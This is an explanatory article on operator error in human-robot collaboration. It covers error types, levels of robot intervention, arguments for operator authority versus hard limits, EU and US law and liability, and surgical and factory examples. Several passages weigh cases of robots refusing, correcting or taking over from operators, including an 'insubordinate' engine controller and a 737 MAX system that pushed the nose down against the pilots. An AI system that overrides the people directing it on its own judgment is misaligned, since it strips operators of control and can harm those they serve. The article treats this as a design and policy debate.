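# Human error in human-robot collaboration, and whether robots should correct or overrule their operators

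## Operators, their errors and the ways a robot can intervene

Human-robot collaboration is work in which a person and a robot share a task, a workspace or the control of a tool. It takes place on assembly lines, in operating theatres, in nuclear plants and in the homes of people with disabilities. Operators sometimes press the wrong button, forget a step or choose a bad plan, and engineers can build the robot to respond by sounding a warning, pushing back against the operator's hand, altering the command, refusing it or taking control. Designers disagree about how strongly a robot should intervene, especially when the operator insists.

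"Operator" here means anyone who commands, guides, programs or maintains a robot, or works beside one, such as a surgeon at a console or a technician who enters a robot's enclosure to service it.

### Five robots and their operators

The classic industrial robot is the welding arm in a car plant, which repeats a stored path behind a fence. It moves with enough speed and force to kill, and a switch on the gate stops it when someone walks in. Its operators are the programmer who writes the path, the line worker who starts the cycle and the technician who clears a jam. The command is usually a program written hours or months before the arm moves. During set-up, the command is a button press on a teach pendant, a hand-held control box that moves the arm directly.

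A cobot is an industrial robot that works near people without a fence. A typical one is a small arm at an assembly bench that holds a housing in place while a worker drives the screws. The worker can command it by pressing a button, speaking or moving the arm by hand. But much of the job may be supervision. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people in a passive supervisory role lose track of what the machine is doing and find it hard to resume control when something unexpected happens.

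A telemanipulator lets an operator control a tool that is somewhere else. In the da Vinci surgical system, the best-known example, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and instruments inside the patient reproduce the movements on a smaller scale. The surgeon commands the instruments through continuous hand motions, all of which pass through software before an instrument moves. Nuclear workers use similar machines. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes remotely operated arms in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers sort radioactive waste.

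A hand-guided surgical robot holds the same tool as the surgeon. The surgeon commands the robot by pushing on the tool, and the robot steers that push along the surgical plan and blocks it near delicate tissue. Imperial College London's page *robot assisted neurosurgery* traces this approach in orthopaedics to the college's Acrobot, which a manufacturer later developed into a commercial product.

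The last setting is care, where a person with little arm movement may use one joystick to steer both a powered wheelchair and the robotic arm mounted on it. The joystick moves in two directions and the arm in six or more, so the user has to switch modes to lift, turn and grip. The person at risk is usually the operator, whereas in the factory and the operating theatre it is often someone else.

What a robot can do about a bad command depends on the type of command. There is time to check a program before anything moves, but only a fraction of a second to check a push on a bone saw. A spoken order such as "bring me the cup" names a goal, whereas the robot has to infer the goal from a joystick movement, which gives only a direction and a speed.

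### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, quotes his working definition of an error as, roughly, any planned mental or physical activity that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. This definition is slightly too narrow for work with robots. A worker who reaches past a moving robot arm for a dropped screw may well get it, and so achieve the goal, but risks a crushed wrist. Operator error therefore also includes actions and omissions that create a danger the operator did not intend.

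In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by intention. An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they went as planned but missed the goal because the plan was inadequate.

A slip is a failure of execution. For example, an operator means to move the robot's arm away from a clamp but presses the key for the opposite direction, or types a speed of 500 instead of 50. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a chemist who transposed two figures when calculating the quantity of an ingredient. The reaction ran with only 70% of the ingredient it needed, causing an explosion that destroyed the plant.

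A lapse is a failure of memory. For example, a technician might switch off a robot's speed limit for a repair, take a phone call and forget to switch it back on. The guide describes a similar case, in which a tanker driver answered a telephone after filling his vehicle and then drove off with the hose still attached. Slips and lapses happen to experienced people doing familiar work, and HSE states that training cannot eliminate them. Better design can make them rarer or less harmful, such as controls that are hard to confuse, visible checklists, or a device that prevents a tanker from leaving while the hose is attached.

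Someone who makes a mistake does the wrong thing believing it is right. Some mistakes come from applying a familiar rule that no longer fits, as when an operator keeps the usual settings after a colleague has fitted a heavier gripper, and the arm overshoots. Others come from reasoning in an unfamiliar situation, for example when a surgeon meets unusual anatomy and misidentifies a duct. HSE describes an operator who knew that a certain tank took about 30 minutes to fill. Nobody had told him that the inlet pipe had been enlarged, so when the level alarms went off early, he ignored them, believing the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed. The remedies for mistakes are training, sound procedures and better information.

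Violations are deliberate, as when a technician tapes down the gate switch to watch the arm at full speed from close by. Sabotage is rare, and most people who break a rule are trying to get the job done. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules. Darby reports that Reason is sceptical of tougher punishment and would rather have procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the job, since the benefits of breaking a rule are immediate and the drawbacks seem remote. HSE lists frequent false alarms and equipment that seems slow to respond among the design features that increase violations, so a robot that interferes could encourage more of them.

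Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of error require different methods of risk management. Robots likewise need different interventions for different types of error. A request for confirmation can catch a slip, because the operator never wanted the movement, but it does little against a mistake, because the operator wanted the movement and will confirm it. An operator who commits a violation knows about the limit and may already be looking for a way round it.

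Unfortunately the robot observes the movement and has no direct access to the intention. The same push on a joystick can be a slip, a mistake or a sound decision. Mistakes are the hardest to recognise even for people: Reason notes, in Darby's review, that they can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate afterwards. Robots do no better at present, according to Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, who write that errors by humans often go undetected by the robot. (They use the words differently from Reason. For them an "error" is a wrong action that stems from lack of knowledge, and a "mistake" is any action that turns out to be wrong.)

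Operators do not cause every bad movement a robot makes. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give the example of a glovebox robot that grasps a sharp object badly, which could breach the robot's protective sleeve. The operator may have steered it wrongly, but the cause could also be a drifting motor, poor lighting or a blocked camera. HSE advises investigators to find out why a person failed and not to stop at "operator error".

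### Wrong commands and unsafe presence

In *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, Askarpour (2020) distinguishes operators who deal with a robot only through an interface from those who are physically close to it, and notes that models of the interface alone leave out the operator's physical safety. The distinction corresponds to two kinds of danger. One is a wrong command, where the operator orders a harmful movement and the robot carries it out. The other is unsafe presence, where the robot moves as it should but can injure a person in its path, such as a worker who leans into the cell to pick up a part.

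Moving too close to a robot and giving it a wrong command raise different questions about authority. When a cobot stops because a hand has come too close, it overrides nobody's considered choice, since no one wanted the collision. The stop may be difficult to engineer, but there is little to argue about in principle. Overruling a wrong command is contentious because somebody did want the movement, perhaps for a good reason that the robot's sensors cannot detect. The two errors can also combine, as when a line worker restarts a cell while a colleague is still inside. Neither the restart nor the colleague's presence would have been harmful without the other.

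### The ladder of intervention

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale for grading how much a machine decides, reproduced in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The scale suits a machine that suggests actions for a person to accept or reject. With operator error, the person acts first by giving a command, and the machine then reacts to it. The possible reactions can also be ranked, from those that leave the operator the most control to those that leave the least.

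Suppose a surgeon at a console steers a cutting instrument toward an artery. Before the operation, the team marked a forbidden region around the artery in the robot's software. Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture or an active constraint.

The lowest level of intervention is to inform. A tone sounds or the screen flashes as the instrument nears the boundary, but the instrument keeps following the surgeon's hand. A warning gives the operator a chance to recover from an error. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give an example: if a person fails at a task 5% of the time, and fails to recover from the failure 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which is roughly true of slips but often false of mistakes. The man at the overflowing tank, for example, dismissed the alarm for the same reason that he had misjudged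 the filling time. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin add that too many false warnings lead people to ignore them all. Even a true warning can come at a bad moment, so in Inagaki's example of an engine fire during take-off, the aircraft's fire bell stays silent until the plane has reached, say, 400 feet.

At the next level of intervention, the robot requires confirmation. The instrument pauses at the boundary until the surgeon presses a pedal. This is a soft limit, one that the operator can cross with a deliberate extra step. Resistance is another kind of soft limit. *Forbidden region virtual fixtures from streaming point clouds* presents a system in which a depth camera maps the object that needs protection. An operator who enters the forbidden region feels a force that opposes further motion, but can overcome it by pushing harder.

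The robot can also scale the command down, so that a centimetre of hand movement moves the tip by a millimetre. Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena (2014), in *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures*, describe controllers that regulate motion "anisotropically", meaning differently in different directions, so that the robot can slow movement toward the artery and leave movement along it free.

The next kind of intervention is refusal. In keyhole surgery, the instrument stops at a boundary however hard the surgeon pushes, and the surgeon decides what to do next. Cui and Rodriguez Y Baena (2023) describe this arrangement in *Proof of Concept Implementation of Forbidden Region Dynamic Active Constraints*, where the system permits safe motions and blocks unsafe ones. A hard limit is a boundary that the operator cannot override by force or confirmation.

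A robot corrects a command by carrying out a changed version of it. If the surgeon pushes diagonally into the boundary, the robot can drop the inward part of the motion and let the instrument glide along the edge. Inagaki argues for correction using a 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded to a terrain warning with maximum thrust, but they had forgotten to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. In his view, automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and it would hardly have overridden the pilots' wishes, because it is hard to imagine a pilot who wants full thrust and full braking together. The surgeon's case is harder because the operation may require cutting close to an artery, and the command contains no such contradiction.

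At the highest level of intervention, the robot takes over. It disconnects the hand controllers and withdraws the instrument by itself. Inagaki would call this trading control, where one party at a time is responsible for a function, as opposed to sharing control, where both act on it at once. He considers the question of who may decide to transfer control one of the most crucial issues in automation, because giving a computer that authority conflicts with the principle that a human must have the final say.

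A robot overrules its operator when it refuses a command, corrects it or takes over. Refusing can do harm, even though it can look like the most cautious of the three, because stopping has consequences too. A wheelchair that halts for an obstacle may halt in the middle of a road, and a surgical instrument may freeze while the surgeon is trying to close a bleeding vessel. In a glovebox, delay keeps the robot near radioactive material for longer, which degrades the robot. Whether stopping is safe depends on what would have happened next, and the robot may have less information about that than the operator does.

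### Four positions

Positions on how far a robot should intervene fall into four groups. The first leaves the final decision to the operator, so the robot may warn and resist but obeys a person who insists. The second would have the robot enforce limits, fixed in advance, that no command can override. The third would blend the operator's input with the robot's own, in proportions that can change from moment to moment. The fourth would let the robot judge each command by its likely consequences and refuse the unsafe ones, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic.

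The positions differ on three questions of fact. The first is how much harm operator error causes, since that is the most harm a robot could prevent by overruling people. The second is whether a robot can tell a mistake from a sound decision, which the fourth position depends on most heavily. The third is how operators react when a robot overrules them, whether they accept it, come to rely on it, or try to bypass it.

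## The case for giving the operator the last word

People who would give the operator the last word accept that operators make errors, but they doubt that a robot with the power to overrule its operator would do less harm. They also object to taking control away from the person who has to answer for the result.

### Billings and Bainbridge

The position developed in aviation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) drew up guidelines for NASA on how much authority an airliner's computers should have. He called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, yet his first principle is that the human operator must be in command. His other principles follow from it. Pilots can only command a flight if they take an active part in it, which requires good information about what the aircraft and its computers are doing. The computers must behave predictably so that the pilot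 notices when they go wrong. Billings also wanted the computers to monitor the pilot, since people fail too, but mainly to raise the alarm.

An alarm can achieve a lot while leaving the operator in control. From 1975, airliners carried a device that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground but left the avoiding manoeuvre to them, and accidents of this type fell sharply. By contrast, one electronic engine controller cut an engine to idle whenever the engine turned too fast, even if the other engines were not running. Billings described this controller as potentially "insubordinate".

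Eight years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove him from the system, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then watches a machine for hours and has to take over when something has already gone wrong, with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge claims that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, so designers have to keep the operator skilled and informed, but she does not conclude that the operator should always prevail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled supervisors would not know what to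 look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

The principle has since spread to robotics. EU-OSHA's *Advanced robotics and automation*, a policy brief from the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends "human in control" as a leading design guideline for robots that work with people, for reasons of health as well as safety. The agency argues that workers who control when and how they work tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and that highly autonomous robots can weaken their sense of control and responsibility for the task. In medicine, the da Vinci surgical robot follows the same principle.

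### Why the operator should decide

Whether a movement is harmful often depends on something the robot cannot measure. A robot that protects an artery relies on a boundary the team marked before the operation. The surgeon may know that the tissue has shifted since then, or that the assistant has just reported bleeding behind the vessel. If the software classes a movement as dangerous and the surgeon wants to make it anyway, the software may lack a fact that the surgeon has.

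Billings credits people with picking out signals from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstract concepts better than the machines of 1991 could. Software has since become very good at picking out signals, so the argument for the operator now rests more on access to information than on superior intelligence.

But the operator's information can be worse than the robot's. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) report that only the newest da Vinci, released in 2024, lets surgeons feel the force on the tissue, while on other surgical robots they have to judge it by eye. The review also warns that surgeons at a console away from the patient may be slow to notice bleeding. A robot that measures the load on its own instruments could detect that a stitch is about to tear before the surgeon sees it. However, sensors can fail. In the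 Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. The argument from knowledge therefore favours the operator when the robot's sensors cannot detect the decisive fact, and it may be hard to tell at the time whether they can.

Another argument is that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a robot should refuse a command. A robot that refuses is carrying out a decision its designers made months or years earlier, and complex environments produce situations that nobody imagined. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, concludes that such situations call for the operator's experience and judgement. Billings cites the airliner that suffered a catastrophic engine failure in 1989 and came down at Sioux City, Iowa. The crew had lost their normal flight controls and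 steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Bainbridge makes the same point about written procedures. They cannot cover every possibility, so managers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

Billings concludes that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, in ultimate command. He compares the Airbus A320 with the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, two airliners of his day. The A320's computers enforced limits on bank and pitch that the pilot could exceed only by switching off parts of the system or by flying below the height or speed at which the limits no longer applied. The MD-11 let the pilot push past its limits with extra force, and Billings preferred this softer approach. He mentions a wide-body airliner that had to bank by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several cases in which pilots exceeded the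 load limits of their aircraft and nearly always recovered, though with damage.

These cases do not settle the matter, because nobody reports the flights that a hard limit saved. Billings concedes that such emergencies are so rare that empirical support for either design is difficult to find.

The argument also applies better to some robots than to others. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so somebody has to keep controlling it. Bainbridge considers automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap, as it is in much of factory robotics. If a robot arm wrongly blocks a weld, the factory may lose a few minutes of production. A surgical robot is more like the aeroplane, since stopping can itself harm the patient.

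One argument for giving the operator the last word is based on responsibility and does not depend on whether the human or the robot has better judgment. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls Billings telling him that we will ultimately hold the human controller responsible, and that we cannot hold people responsible for things over which they lack full authority. The same mismatch between responsibility and authority exists in the cockpit. Amy Pritchett points out in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that under US rules the pilot in command is responsible for the flight, however much of it the automation performs.

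Engineers can realign authority and responsibility by giving the operator more authority, but lawmakers can also do so by moving responsibility to whoever designed the limit. Billings wants to give the operator authority because he assumes that ultimate responsibility will stay with the human. If the manufacturer were responsible for every wrongful refusal, this argument for giving the operator the last word would be much weaker.

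### Stop buttons, enabling switches and consoles

The most familiar device for keeping people in charge of a robot is the emergency stop, a red button that halts the machine whatever its program is doing. It either cuts power to the motors at once or first brings the arm to a controlled stop. After the button is released, the robot still needs a separate start command to restart.

A technician who works close to a moving arm has to keep the three-position enabling switch on the teach pendant half-pressed. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

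A mode selector, often a key switch, sets whether the arm runs its program at full speed or moves slowly under manual control, typically at no more than 250 millimetres a second. It also stops someone at another panel from starting the automatic cycle while a technician is inside the enclosure.

These devices give the operator the last word on stopping the robot, but not on moving it. An industrial robot will not start its automatic cycle while the gate is open, even if the worker keeps pressing the button. Factory practice therefore lends little support to the wider claim that a robot should make a movement if its operator insists on it.

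Confirmation prompts let the operator insist. Billings reports two occasions when pilots shut off the fuel to both engines of an airliner shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controls. He suggests that an aircraft should ask the pilot to confirm any critical action that the crew cannot undo, and carry it out if the pilot does. He also worries that pilots may come to confirm without much thought. Bainbridge adds that a computer should usually check the effects of an action instead of comparing the operator's steps with an expected sequence, since there may be several good ways to reach the same result.

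The surgeon's console gives the operator the most direct control. It has no stored program to interrupt, and a sensor at the viewer disables the instruments when the surgeon looks away. The software filters out tremor, but the surgeon directs every movement of the tool, including harmful ones.

The right to reverse an automatic action is of little use if the operator cannot easily exercise it. The aircraft maker Piper once tried to prevent landings with the wheels up by fitting a device that lowered them automatically at low speed and low power. Pilots flying slowly on purpose, at a safe height, had to keep pressing a bypass switch to hold the wheels up. Billings notes that this was difficult when they needed both hands to fly the aircraft.

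### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest EU law comes to a right to the last word. It requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it in a safe state.

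On a natural reading of the Act, an AI system's refusal of a surgeon's command is an output that somebody should be able to reverse. That person need not be the surgeon, because the Act leaves it to the hospital or factory to choose a competent overseer. The words "appropriate and proportionate" also leave room for refusals that happen too fast for anyone to reverse. The article does not apply to a simple speed limit in conventional software, because such software does not count as AI under the Act.

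Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending act, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as AI used in employment or critical infrastructure, as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, records a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. The rules for industrial robots are more complicated because the Omnibus also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. The duties on the robots' AI may therefore come through machinery law rather than directly from Article 14.

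The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop on most machines and gives stop commands priority over start commands. It also requires machines to block some commands. If a machine has an interlocked guard, its dangerous functions must not start while the guard is open. Operators must be able to check that the danger zone is empty before starting the machine, or else the controls must prevent a start while anyone is inside. For work that requires an open guard, the regulation permits a special mode in which the machine moves only while the operator holds down a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

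These compulsory refusals protect people in the machine's path and do not require the robot to judge whether the operator's plan is good.

Surgical robots fall under medical device law. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has cleared da Vinci models by comparing them with devices already on the market. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule about who should prevail when the surgeon and the software disagree.

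The EU rules rank safe design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by protective measures, with warnings and training last. Machinery law uses the same order. A manufacturer that could reasonably prevent an error by design therefore cannot just tell the operator to be careful, which discourages designers from giving the operator the last word. Still, none of these laws generally bans overruling the operator, and only machinery law clearly requires it, in narrowly defined situations.

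### Who is liable when the robot gets it wrong

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

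Suppose a surgeon tries to clamp a bleeding vessel, but the robot wrongly stops the instrument at a virtual boundary that no longer matches the anatomy, and the patient is injured. The patient can claim against the manufacturer, arguing that a surgical robot should not prevent a surgeon from stopping a haemorrhage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs. It can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

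The manufacturer may argue that the hospital's team drew the boundary in the wrong place, or that the surgeon ignored a pedal that would have released the instrument. The hospital or the surgeon may then be liable for negligence under national law. If the robot was also defective, their share of the blame does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If the robot had no release pedal, it is hard to see what the surgeon did wrong at that moment, although the decision to use the robot might still be open to criticism.

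If a robot could have blocked a harmful command but did not, the most obvious claim is against the operator who gave the command or the operator's employer. The manufacturer's liability depends on why the robot failed to intervene. If the robot lacked a safeguard that the law required against that danger, such as an interlock on a gate, the court presumes a defect. If its blocking function malfunctioned, the claimant can rely on the malfunction.

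The case is harder if the robot never had a blocking function and a competitor's robot did. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. But as blocking functions spread, people may become entitled to expect them.

American claims fall mainly under state law. In many states the claimant must show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Injured factory workers have a particular reason to sue the robot's manufacturer, because workers' compensation usually bars them from suing their employer for negligence.

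Keenan and colleagues write that blame in robotic surgery may involve the surgeon, the hospital, the bedside assistant and the manufacturer, and that many jurisdictions have no settled precedent for dividing it. They describe a gallbladder operation in which a robot's arm moved spontaneously and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged both device malfunction and improper use, and it was settled for $700,000, so no court ruled on who was at fault. None of the individual cases they list is about a robot that overruled its surgeon.

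### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that giving a person the final decision can be a way of giving that person the blame. In a 2019 passage that appears in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that the human in an automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". She calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, although the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

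One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve had received the command to close, and the operators thought this meant the valve was closed. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The operators had formal control of the plant, but the panel did not give them the information they needed to use that control.

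The same thing could happen beside a robot. A technician might supervise an arm from a few metres away, with an emergency stop in her hand, when the arm misidentifies an object and swings into a colleague half a second later. An accident report could truthfully state that she had a stop button and did not press it. A surgeon who confirms the fortieth warning of the day, after 39 false ones, has likewise formally approved the movement. The Straits Times column concludes that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it, because machines act faster than people can check and people tend to trust them even after a warning.

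Court records provide only weak evidence that surgeons are in this position. Keenan and colleagues found 61 American malpractice cases over robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021, and the most common allegation was negligent surgery. Adverse event reports to the US regulator, by contrast, mostly concern device malfunctions. This difference fits Elish's account, but most of the malfunction reports involve no injury, and malpractice suits by nature target clinicians and hospitals. The defence also won 78% of the cases from 2014 to 2021, so the courts were not automatically blaming clinicians.

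Defenders of the last word can reply that the arrangement Elish describes only resembles the one they support. Billings asked for an operator who takes part throughout, understands what the automation is doing and can predict what it will do next, not a person with a stop button at the end of the process. The technician with half a second to react meets none of these conditions. By his principle that responsibility requires authority, it would be wrong to blame her. The remedy is either to give her time, information and a usable control or to stop treating her as responsible.

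The reply is consistent, but it limits the position to situations in which the operator has time to act. Bainbridge accepted this limit in 1983. For failures that unfold within seconds without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. The same limit is relevant to industrial arms, which can reach a worker's hand in a fraction of a second.

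## The case for limits that no command can cross

Bainbridge argued for automatic responses to sudden failures, and supporters of hard limits extend that argument to other dangers. They believe a few dangers are clear enough for engineers to rule them out before work begins, whatever the operator later commands. For example, a robot at an assembly bench should never crush a hand, and a bone cutter should never stray outside the planned cut.

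A robot can obey a fixed limit without inferring why the operator gave a command. A cutter confined to the planned cut stops at its edge whether the surgeon slipped or misread the anatomy. Engineers can also examine a fixed limit in advance. In *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2017) built a mathematical model of a worker who may repeat, omit or mistime the steps of a task shared with a robot, and used software to search for sequences that endanger the worker. They want designers to add a protective measure against every such sequence that seems relevant, however improbable. The search covers only the errors in the model, and the team capped the number of errors to keep the search manageable. A similar search would be much harder for a robot that weighed each command on its merits.

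The drawback of a hard limit is that it blocks even sound commands that would cross it. Supporters therefore want few limits, set where a competent operator would almost never want to cross them.

### Force and distance in factories

The main safety rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, an international standard in two parts. The February 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, which had been a separate specification for cobots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU recognised both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Regulators now presume that a manufacturer who follows them meets the safety requirements they cover in the 2006 Machinery Directive.

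The standard sets default reliability levels for safety functions. The emergency stop, which the operator presses, needs performance level c. The protective stop, which sensors trigger automatically, needs the stricter level d, as does the function that holds a robot to 250 millimetres a second in reduced-speed mode. At level d, a dangerous failure should occur less than once in a million hours. Designers may depart from these defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment, so the limits restrict the worker more than the engineers who configure the robot.

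Power and force limiting, one of the two main kinds of protection the standard offers for cobots, allows the arm to touch someone but keeps the contact too weak to injure. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, where the arm bumps a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, where it clamps a body part against something solid.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. In a bump, the energy of motion, ½mv², goes into compressing the tissue, which stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives a peak force of F = v√(mk), where v is the speed of contact, m the effective mass of the robot arm and body part together, and k the stiffness of the tissue. If m is 0.6 kilograms and k is 75,000 newtons per metre, a bump at 1 metre a second peaks at about 212 newtons, roughly the weight of 22 kilograms. If the limit for that body part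 were 140 newtons, the robot arm could move no faster than 0.66 metres a second.

This calculation does not help someone whose hand is already trapped, because even a slow arm can keep squeezing, so the controller has to limit the force in those cases. The standard also sets limits on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges. A cobot that is harmless with a padded gripper may exceed them when it picks up a piece of sheet metal.

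Speed and separation monitoring tries to prevent contact altogether. Sensors around the robot track the people nearby, and the arm stops if anyone comes closer than a protective distance. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, note that this depends on external observer systems built into the work area. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

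Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the protective distance. Sh is how far the person can move while the system reacts and the robot brakes. Sr is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd allows for error in the measured position of the person, and Zr for error in the position of the robot.

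Suppose a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves toward the person at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4, or 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and, if it brakes at a constant rate, another 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2, or 0.15 metres, before it stops. With 0.10 metres for C, Zd and Zr together, the protective distance is 0.99 metres.

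Nearly two-thirds of that distance comes from the person's own movement, and every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. If the arm moves at half a metre a second and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the protective distance falls to about 0.59 metres. A robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and keep working for longer before it has to stop. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* argues that manufacturers could make the method more practical by improving how their robots stop and publishing better data on their stopping performance.

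Once the person has moved away, the robot can resume its path automatically, so a false alarm delays production by only a few seconds. Few settings, if any, are better suited to a hard limit. The ISO (2025) standard excludes harder cases, such as medical and healthcare robots and aids for people with physical impairments.

### Boundaries in bone

Surgeons already work with hard limits when they use hand-guided robots for knee and hip replacement. Bone suits these limits, called virtual fixtures, because it is rigid and shows up clearly on a scan.

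The team first takes a CT scan, and planning software uses it to calculate the size and position of the implant and the volume of bone to remove. The cutter may move only within that volume. In the operating theatre, the surgeon must then register the plan to the patient, which means locating the scanned bone for the robot. The surgeon fixes pins in the bone to hold markers that a camera can follow, and touches a series of points on the bone with a tracked probe. Software rotates and shifts the scanned surface to fit those points as closely as possible, usually by minimising the sum of the squared distances between the points and the surface.

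After that, the robot enforces the boundary. The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate* describes Imperial College's Acrobot, whose arm reacts to the surgeon's actions and restricts motion to a predefined volume. The surgeon can move the cutter freely inside the volume, but the motors push back at the edge, typically with a force that grows with the distance past the boundary. If a surgeon pushed with 40 newtons against an arm with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, the cutter would move 2 millimetres past the boundary, so engineers make the arm as stiff as they can.

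Cobb and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, tested Acrobot in partial knee replacement, where the surgeon resurfaces only one side of the joint. They randomly allocated 27 patients (28 knees) to robotic or conventional surgery, then used CT scans to measure the angle between the thigh and shin bones. All 13 knees in the robotic group were within 2 degrees of the planned angle, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. The robotic operations took longer. Pain and function scores over the first three months showed only a trend in the robot's favour.

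Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012), in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*, examined 11 surviving patients from each group seven years after their operations. On the Oxford knee score, where 12 is best and higher is worse, the robotic group averaged 14 and the conventional group 24. The comparison excludes three conventional patients who had already needed a second operation because of pain, so if anything it understates the robotic group's advantage. But 22 patients is a very small sample, and the researchers worked at the college that had developed the robot.

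A much larger trial, RACER-Knee, has since produced a less encouraging result. Published in August 2026, it tested Stryker's Mako arm, which also confines the saw to a planned zone. University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes as a surgeon* reports that 339 patients took part at ten British hospitals, under 33 surgeons. The surgeons made sham incisions so that patients could not tell which operation they had received. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that legs in the robotic group ended up 2.0 degrees from the planned alignment, against 2.8 degrees in the conventional group. A year later, the two groups scored 49.2 and 50.2 on a questionnaire about how far patients could forget their artificial joint (higher is better), a difference well within chance. Sixteen patients in each group had serious adverse events, and the robot added about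 10.5 minutes and £950 to each operation.

Vaishya suggests that more precise execution will not help patients if the plan itself is imperfect, since surgeons have not settled which alignment is best. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis *Comparative Efficacy and Precision of Robot-Assisted vs. Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty* finds better alignment with robotic assistance but not consistently better function.

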